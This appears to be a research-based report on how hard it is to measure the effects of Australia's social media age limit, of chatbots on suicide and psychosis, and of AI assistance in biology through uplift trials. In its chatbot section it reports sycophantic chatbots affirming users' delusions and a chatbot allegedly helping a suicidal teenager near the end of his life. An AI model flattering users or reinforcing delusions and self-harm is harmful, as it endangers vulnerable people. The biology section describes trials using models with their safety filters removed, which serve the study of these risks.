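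The most objective data will come from a small minority of families. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) reports that 3,036 children were eligible for optional phone tracking, which records which apps they use and for how long. Parents and children in 940 families agreed, 318 children installed the software, and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. Families completed the paperwork to link 443 children's survey answers to school test results and 283 children's answers to health records. More may join later, but families that agree may differ from those that refuse.

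About half the sample may drop out at each survey, so eSafety expects only 450 to 560 pairs in the last survey, at the end of 2027. By then, the limit will no longer apply to any child who was 14 or older at the start, because they will all have turned 16.

The law requires a government review within two years but, unlike Scotland's alcohol law, has no expiry date. The review is due to start in 2027, and eSafety expects to publish its final report in early 2028, so the reviewers may have to begin without eSafety's full results.

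### Who can serve as the comparison group?

Because the age limit took effect nationwide on one date, researchers can compare children with their own past, with slightly older teenagers or with children abroad. The first comparison is the easiest, but the first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second in March and April. In the second survey, children reported doing more homework, and eSafety warned that the school calendar might explain it. Teenagers also tend to use social media more as they get older, so if their use stays level, the law may have prevented a rise.

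Barnes and colleagues used regression discontinuity to compare teenagers on either side of the age limit. A teenager one month short of 16 is much like one who turned 16 a month ago, but the limit applies only to the younger one. They recruited 436 adolescents and followed up 408 of them about three months after the law began. Most were too far from their sixteenth birthday for this comparison, so the main analysis of daily social media use relied on 49 adolescents below the age limit and 38 above it.

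They estimated a difference of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which rules out almost nothing. They had designed the study to detect a difference as large as 90% daily use on one side of the threshold and 45% on the other. Australians can also get a learner's driving permit at 16, so social media use might change at that age for reasons other than the age limit.

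A cruder comparison of the same adolescents gives a more favourable result for the law. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. Difference-in-differences on the unrounded figures gives a reduction of about 17 percentage points. The law should have its largest effect on the platforms it covers, but the same calculation for daily use of those platforms gives a reduction of only 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The older group's first answers were also inconsistent, since 89 of the 100 reported using a restricted platform every day but only 80 reported using social media every day, perhaps because some did not count YouTube. The 17-point figure is therefore probably too high.

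The government could have made evaluation easier by starting in some states six months before the others. Researchers could then have compared children under the limit with Australian children of the same age, in the same season, who were not yet under it. The arrangement would have been imperfect, since some teenagers would have had friends across a state border and platforms would have needed to check location as well as age.

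### Fewer accounts, almost as much use

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), published in July, gave results for 803 children aged 10 to 15 about three months after the law began.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used YouTube in the past four weeks | 78.0% | 73.6% |
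| Used TikTok in the past four weeks | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child used social media but the parent was unaware | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About three in five children used social media at least daily in both surveys. The researchers found no significant change in sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress.

Much of the press coverage focused on the 81.5%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026), a newspaper report, described it as more than 8 in 10 "Australian teenagers", although 336 of the 803 children were aged 10 to 12. The figure also depends heavily on YouTube, which children can legally watch without an account. Account ownership is a better measure of platforms' compliance, and it fell by about a fifth.

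The fall in parents' awareness is a possible harm. Children may have started hiding their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Publicity before the start date could also have made parents unusually alert in the first survey. More encouragingly, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%. Use had hardly changed, so news coverage and talk at school may have shifted their beliefs.

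### A measure that fails and a measure nobody carried out

A measure fails if people carry it out and the expected benefit does not follow, but if they never carry it out, the results are weak evidence about whether the idea behind it was right. The 1995 needle-exchange panel and Scotland's evaluators both checked first whether the measure had been carried out. In Australia, the equivalent check is whether platforms removed under-16s' accounts, and they mostly did not.

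Only 13% of the children had an account before the law but not three months later. Most of that group still used the platforms without an account, and 3% of all the children had lost their accounts and stopped using restricted platforms. Another 5% had an account in the second survey but not in the first.

Such low compliance could hide a real benefit. Suppose that losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If the law affects 15% of children and leaves the rest unchanged, the average improvement is

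0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 standard deviations.

Suppose researchers survey the same children twice and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6. They would need about 6.3/d² children for an 80% chance of detecting an average change of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share of children affected | Average effect | Children needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.006 | about 174,000 |
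| 15% | 0.03 | about 7,000 |
| 50% | 0.10 | about 630 |
| 100% | 0.20 | about 160 |

The three-month survey was far too small to detect an effect of 0.03, and eSafety used a stricter 1% significance level because it was testing many outcomes. The final survey will probably be too small even if half the children are affected. National health records cover many more children, which would reduce the role of chance, but they would not separate the law's effect from other changes in the same years.

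Researchers could instead compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them, which eSafety plans to do. But those who lost their accounts may have stricter parents or care less about social media, so selection bias could create an apparent difference in wellbeing or hide a real one.

The unchanged wellbeing scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether social media harms teenagers. They are better evidence that the law, as platforms applied it in the first three months, did not greatly improve average wellbeing.

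### Can platforms make the limit work?

Blaming disappointing results on poor compliance can make it impossible to show that the policy failed. Barnes and colleagues considered whether an age limit is inadequate because social media is a habit with real social uses and teenagers are motivated to get around restrictions. A limit that nobody can enforce at a reasonable cost is also a policy failure.

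The children's explanations suggest that enforcement could improve. Of the 357 who still had accounts, 50% said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, which is fairly easy to fix. But 37% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong (they could give more than one reason). Only 7% had used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country, though few children needed one while platforms did so little to check ages.

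Stricter checks could raise that number. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks began, but also that subscriptions to some VPN services there rose by more than 1,000%. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from British visitors using VPNs to appear to be in another country.

A later survey shows little sign of improvement. AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported in June that 78% of under-16s surveyed by Pureprofile, a market research company, still used social media. Only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and nearly half of those said they could pass as over 16. The survey is weak evidence, and Pureprofile also supplied some of the families in eSafety's study. In July eSafety reported some improvement by the industry but still had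 concerns about five platforms.

The government could make later results easier to interpret by deciding now what level of compliance would count as a fair test. For example, it might say it will reconsider the limit if account ownership among under-16s stays below 10% for a year and wellbeing does not improve.

### Larger fines and foreign imitators

The five platforms were Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, which eSafety had been investigating since at least March 2026. A company has not necessarily broken the law if a child still has an account. The regulator looks at "systems and processes, not individual accounts" (quoted in AEI's *Is Australian social media age gating working*), so it needs evidence of what companies did internally. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026,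 *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*).

By October the maximum fine was A$109.2 million, and eSafety could summon current and former employees for questioning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action over all five platforms. In an interview quoted in Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026), she said the regulator was using its new powers "to prepare her case". The law is also being challenged, and Australia's highest court heard the case in November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

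Ministers treated the poor early numbers as a reason for tougher enforcement. They also compared the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is partly fair, because a drinking age can be worthwhile even if some teenagers get alcohol. But platforms had not asked half of the children who kept their accounts to verify their age, which is more like a shop selling alcohol without asking for identification.

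During the same period, critics argued that the approach was flawed. AEI, an American think tank, objected that every method of checking age is either easy to get around or prone to mistakes. The three-month results cannot settle this disagreement, because so many children had not had their age checked. If platforms start checking everyone and most under-16s still keep their accounts, the critics will have a much stronger case.

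Other governments pursued similar limits before eSafety published its first results. France's National Assembly voted for an under-15 limit in January 2026, seven weeks after Australia's began. Britain announced plans for an under-16 limit in June, the month before the results came out, and Denmark, Malaysia, Poland, Slovenia and Spain were considering similar measures. The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026) noted that many countries wanted to copy the limit even as evidence mounted that it had done little.

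Once a country adopts its own limit, it is no longer a clean comparison for Australia. But countries are starting at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones if the late ones survey their children before the limit begins and ask the same questions.

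## Chatbots, self-harm and delusions: rare harms among very many users

Australia's parliament hoped its social media age limit would help teenagers in general, so a survey of a few thousand families had some chance of showing whether it worked. The main worry about AI chatbots is much rarer harms. Most users come to no obvious harm, but some have died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Others have developed psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and often have delusions (false beliefs that persist despite evidence against them).

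Do some chatbots make suicide or psychosis more likely, for whom, and compared with what? The comparison matters because a lonely person using a chatbot might otherwise have phoned a friend, browsed a forum that encourages self-harm, or had nobody to talk to. The product also matters, because people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for all kinds of tasks, while companion chatbots such as Replika play a friend or partner. A company can also change its chatbot's behavior overnight.

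A direct trial would recruit people who were suicidal or close to psychosis and randomly assign half of them to use a chatbot suspected of making them worse, which no ethics committee should approve. A trial that asked vulnerable people to stop using a chatbot would be easier to justify, but some of them rely on it and might suffer without it. A trial among ordinary users would also be easier to justify, but suicide is so rare among them that the trial would need millions of participants.

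### Testing chatbots on simulated patients

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them. If a man believes his neighbours are spying on him, a sycophantic chatbot may give him more reasons to believe it, whereas a friend might question the belief.

Researchers can study this without endangering anyone by having a program simulate a patient. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a system that simulates five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability in 30 scenarios and rates the risk at each turn of the conversation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that chatbots responded inappropriately by clinical standards when researchers gave them written mental health scenarios. Many such tests last five turns or fewer, while Morrin notes that harmful escalation often takes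 hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations.

These tests are good evidence that chatbots can produce dangerous replies, but they cannot show how those replies affect people, because a simulated patient cannot lose sleep, get worse, or stop chatting and call a relative.

### Case reports, lawsuits and news stories

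In April 2025 a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. According to Morrin, the chatbot allegedly gave him harmful help near the end. Chat logs can be strong evidence that a chatbot behaved badly, and a court may need little more to find a company negligent, but they are weaker evidence that the person would have lived if the chatbot had responded better.

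Doctors have also published case reports. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions were reinforced by a chatbot, though the doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause. Another report describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed severe mania with delusions over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. This looks like stronger evidence that a chatbot contributed, but bipolar disorder often begins at about that age, and people who are becoming manic often sleep little and throw themselves into new projects, so his heavy use may have been an early symptom.

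*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million users in July 2025. At a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly the US rate, about 98,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have used it shortly before. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 20%, there would be 19,600 more deaths a year, but nobody could tell from the individual stories which deaths it had caused.

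In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) analysed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which covered 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. These are counts of articles, so a death that several newspapers covered is counted several times. The articles usually relied on chat logs or screenshots as evidence, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation.

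Among articles that gave the person's age and the severity of the outcome, 19 of the 21 about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. A child's death is far more likely to reach a newspaper than a child's stay in hospital, so these figures don't show that children are at greater risk. Reporters also look for cases that resemble those already in the news, so the stories would probably be consistent whether or not chatbots posed a credible risk. This weakens Chung and colleagues' argument that the consistency of the stories points to such a risk.

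### What psychiatric records show

Health records include cases that never make the news. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. Eleven of the cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in possibly helpful ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

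The search found a relevant mention of a chatbot for only 126 patients, or 0.2%. Many more must have used one, but staff did not routinely ask, so the true number of harmed patients could be much higher than 38. The balance between harm and benefit is also unreliable, because a doctor has more reason to record that a chatbot worsened a patient's paranoia than that it helped her plan her meals. The researchers could not know what would have happened to any of these patients without a chatbot.

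Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used similar methods in the United States for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026, and classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had worsened their psychotic symptoms. The Danish figure for delusions alone is similar, at 0.02%, but the similarity may only show that doctors in both places rarely ask about chatbots.

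Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise if doctors take a fuller history when they first meet a patient. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 cases and triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. Almost all of the 28 had already received outpatient treatment or psychiatric medication.

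Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the notes after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which it later acknowledged was sycophantic. This timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cases, because more than half of the study period came after its release and chatbot use was growing quickly throughout.

### Surveys and company counts

Buck and Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify those with signs of psychosis risk. Among the 846 who had used generative AI, the higher-risk group used it more heavily and more personally:

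| | Higher risk | Lower risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.1 |
| Believed they had found hidden truths through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% | 5.8 |
| Believed AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.3 |

These odds ratios are large, but the survey measured chatbot use and symptoms at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. A person prone to paranoia will probably have paranoid thoughts about AI, just as earlier generations had them about radio and television, so the last two rows partly measure the same thing twice. People who had never used generative AI had about the same average risk score as people who had, which is weak evidence against a large effect on the typical user. This comparison is of little use for detecting a rare effect, especially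 because only 106 people had never used generative AI.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters. It found that using chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing about a year later. This at least establishes an order of events, but only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, which depends on assumptions about why people left.

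Companies can count distressed users on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gioino (2026) reported in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* that the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week. For the same number of users, the second is about 560,000.

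Those numbers show that many ChatGPT users are in crisis, but not whether ChatGPT caused the crises. To work that out, researchers would need to know how common such crises are among similar people who do not use it. Small errors by the software that flags conversations can also distort the estimates substantially. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the published rate would be almost twice the true one.

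Bergson and colleagues thought their figure of 0.013% agreed with OpenAI's figures. The comparison is doubtful because their figure is the share of patients with a recorded problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users, or of messages, flagged in a week.

### Randomised trials of ordinary use

Researchers can ethically run trials with ordinary users if they measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, which included OpenAI staff, randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

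On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, either change could have had another cause, such as the season. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so this result is only a correlation.

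Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. The assigned mode affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. If voice makes people talk longer, and longer use does harm, the adjustment would hide part of voice's harm.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Two weeks off reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People also saw others in person more often. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

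This is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use makes people a little lonelier, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who completed the two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. This may be partly why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study also excluded people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most attached to it.

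Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. In another study, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day worked better than texting an AI. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mental health chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in the short term, though the trials did not systematically record adverse events.

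None of these trials could detect an effect on suicide. At the US rate, a group of 981 people would have about 0.01 suicides in four weeks. Even if a chatbot multiplied the risk by ten, a trial of that size and length would probably record none.

### Three million people in each group

How large would a trial have to be? Let p be the yearly suicide rate without the chatbot and r the proportional increase that it causes. For a rare outcome, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is about

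n = 7.85 × (2 + r) / (p × r²).

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With p = 0.00014 and r = 0.2, n is about 3.1 million. One group would then have about 430 suicides in a year and the other about 520. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 30 between two such groups, so a gap much smaller than 90 would leave the result in doubt.

| Increase in suicide risk | People needed in each group | Expected deaths in a year |
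|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| 20% | 3.1 million | 430 and 520 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 79 and 118 |
| 100% | 168,000 | 24 and 47 |

A chatbot is unlikely to affect everyone equally. Suppose that 1% of users have ten times the average suicide risk, and that the chatbot doubles their risk and doesn't affect the other users. Those 1% account for 10% of all suicides, so the total rises by 10%. To detect this, a study of the general public would need nearly 12 million people in each group, while a study of the vulnerable 1% would need only about 17,000. But researchers would first have to find these vulnerable people, and could not ethically assign them to a chatbot suspected of causing harm.

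A national time series would not answer the question either. In Britain, the share of 16- to 64-year-olds reporting a common mental health problem rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2025, *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*), but ChatGPT existed for only the last two of those years.

### Introducing a safeguard in random order

A company can randomise when users receive protection from a harm, even though researchers cannot randomise the harm itself. Suppose a company has built a safeguard that detects signs of suicidal thinking and offers to connect the user with a crisis line. It could randomly divide its users into ten groups and switch on the safeguard for one more group each week. In the fifth week, half of the users would have the safeguard, and a holiday or a celebrity's death would affect both halves alike.

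This is much easier to justify than a trial of the harm, because the study adds no danger and everyone has the safeguard within ten weeks. Delaying a measure that strong evidence already supports would still be wrong, but many chatbot safeguards lack such evidence, and some could backfire. Morrin warns that abruptly refusing to discuss suicide may resemble a therapist walking out of the room, and cites research linking early or imposed endings in psychotherapy to poorer outcomes.

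Even the largest companies would struggle to measure deaths this way. To detect a 20% fall in suicides within one month, a company would need about 30 million users in each group. Flagged conversations are far more common than suicides. If 0.15% of users have one each week, a company could detect a 20% fall within one week with about 240,000 users in each group.

But that count is a proxy for harm, and it could mislead as machine-measured tar did. Users who meet a refusal may stop mentioning suicide or switch to another chatbot, and the number of flagged conversations would then fall even if no one were safer. Morrin suggests monitoring users as well as their conversations, by asking them how certain they are of their beliefs, how they slept, and whether they accepted help.

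Researchers have shown that randomly assigning chatbot behaviour is practical. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users in a study of 1,506 British adults, each exposed to the AI once. A company could similarly vary sycophancy for low-risk volunteers, with clinicians watching for trouble.

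OpenAI's 2025 report on distressed users compared the model's replies before and after an update, rather than testing a safeguard in this way. It estimated that replies falling short of OpenAI's own standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65%. In difficult conversations on the same subjects, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. These results are useful, but the report did not measure whether users felt better, sought care or survived. OpenAI's part in the trial by Fang and colleagues shows that a company can help to publish randomised research on its users' wellbeing, though that trial compared voices and topics, not safeguards.

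### Who has the data

AI companies have users' conversations but not their medical and death records, which hospitals and registries keep. OpenAI may know that a user stopped logging in but not that he died. Bergson and colleagues had medical notes but no chat logs. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a guide for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) found that each company was developing its safeguards largely alone, and that legal worries and competition limited what companies shared.

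Combining the two kinds of data would make much smaller studies possible. In a case-control study, researchers could compare the past chatbot use of people who have just had a first psychotic episode with that of similar people who have not. If 10% of the controls were heavy users, a study with about 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of an episode among heavy users. Using company logs would also avoid the doubts about parents' memories that arose in the aspirin studies.

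Confounding would remain the main difficulty, since distress can lead to heavy chatbot use. Changes to the models could help, because users do not choose when a company makes a model more or less sycophantic. If crises among existing users rose just after a model became more sycophantic and fell when the company reversed the change, their earlier distress would be a poor explanation.

Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, and that patients who consent donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. The privacy risks are serious because months of messages to a chatbot can be very intimate. Asking for consent also brings back selection bias, and families would have to decide for patients who have died.

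### Acting before anyone has proved causation

Østergaard says the Danish study does not show a direct causal link. He still urges people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots, and argues that it is too risky to let companies judge the safety of their own products. As with aspirin, advice to patients needs less evidence than a broad restriction would.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and is fairly cheap to follow. Operators must publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This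 count will show whether the procedure is operating but not whether it helps, and the law does not require companies to compare users who had a safeguard with users who did not.

Australia went further for children. In September 2025 eSafety, which also enforces the social media age limit, registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots from March 2026. They require services to keep minors away from sexual material and from content that promotes suicide or self-harm, using age checks where necessary. One good reason to protect children first is that they cannot properly consent to the risk. But age limits would miss most of the known cases of psychosis. The youngest of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt was 17, and their median age was 27.5.

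American states have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

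The suits may produce evidence as well as penalties. It took lawsuits to expose what tobacco companies knew about light cigarettes, and the states could similarly obtain internal research on chatbots. Meanwhile, a company facing a dozen lawsuits has a strong reason not to start a study that might find its product harmful. A legislature could require large companies to test safeguards in random order and publish the results.

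### Support that a restriction might remove

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, told Gioino that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped people, and that most people who should be in mental health care are not. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis could do harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of losing an AI companion probably vary with circumstances, so a sudden ban could hurt some users even if it protected others.

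A small benefit to most users could outweigh a serious harm to a few. Suppose that everyone starts with the same risk of suicide, and that a chatbot raises it by 20% for one user in 20. If it lowered the risk for everyone else by just over 1%, the total number of suicides would not change. But a trial would need more than a billion people in each group to detect a 1% fall, so no study will show directly whether such a benefit exists. The possibility is a good argument against banning chatbots for everyone, but a poor one against making them less sycophantic, because that need not take support away from anybody.

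Doctors can restrict chatbot access more selectively than legislators can. The doctors who treated the patient with substance-induced mania suggest agreeing with patients, where clinically necessary, on a plan to restrict their access while they are acutely psychotic. A hospital that offered such plans could compare its patients' outcomes with those of patients at hospitals that had not yet started.

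## AI help with dangerous biology: trials on harmless substitutes

Chatbot companies can count users in crisis, but governments want to prevent even the first biological attack in which an AI model helps someone make and release a dangerous virus they could not otherwise have made. To test directly whether access to AI makes such an attack more likely to succeed, researchers would have to give AI models to half of a group of would-be attackers and count the outbreaks. Even a milder trial, in which volunteers built a real pathogen in a secure laboratory, would teach them a dangerous skill and risk the pathogen escaping.

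Researchers instead run uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task compared with other resources, usually the internet. The task, such as a quiz, a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials, is a safe stand-in for the dangerous one. Stand-ins can mislead badly, as they did with low-tar cigarettes, so the value of these studies depends on how well success at the safe task predicts success at the real one.

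### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves.

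Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in these tasks cannot replicate by itself and is generally simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The scientists assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

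| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, at 80% against 63%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tested many outcomes and one could easily have been significant by chance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion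 rate on 21 of them.

### What nine completions can rule out

The main result depends on the nine participants who completed all three core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have at least four of the nine completions by chance about 76% of the time (the reported P = 0.759). Active Site pointed out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

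The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result on the same test.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. Outside forecasters also overestimated success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

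The trial is good evidence against those high success rates. Four completions among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, well below 27%. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, and that ratio is inside the confidence interval. The trial showed that beginners with mid-2025 models rarely finished in eight weeks, but it did not establish whether AI doubled their chances.

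Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it fits the pattern of small advantages at most steps.

Small advantages could matter because an attacker has to complete every step. If AI raised the chance of success by 20% at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise about 2.5-fold. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, but it had too few participants to detect the effect reliably.

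### Much better answers on a screen

Studies of written and computer tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported accuracy of just over 17% for novices with AI and about 5% for novices with only the internet, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

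The study used eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people who could program did the longer computing tasks, each either with AI or without it. The novices using AI outscored experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the sets, the AI models alone scored higher than the novices using them.

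On one long virology task, participants did no better with AI, averaging 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. All of them had received the key scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it. This suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information, which is less of an obstacle once a person is working in a laboratory.

Anthropic found a similar gap between planning and doing. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use a Claude 4 model with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. But when Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory work in 2024, it saw no benefit from AI, partly because everyone did surprisingly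 well. Each group in the planning trials had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies and listed only Anthropic as having reported a human uplift trial.

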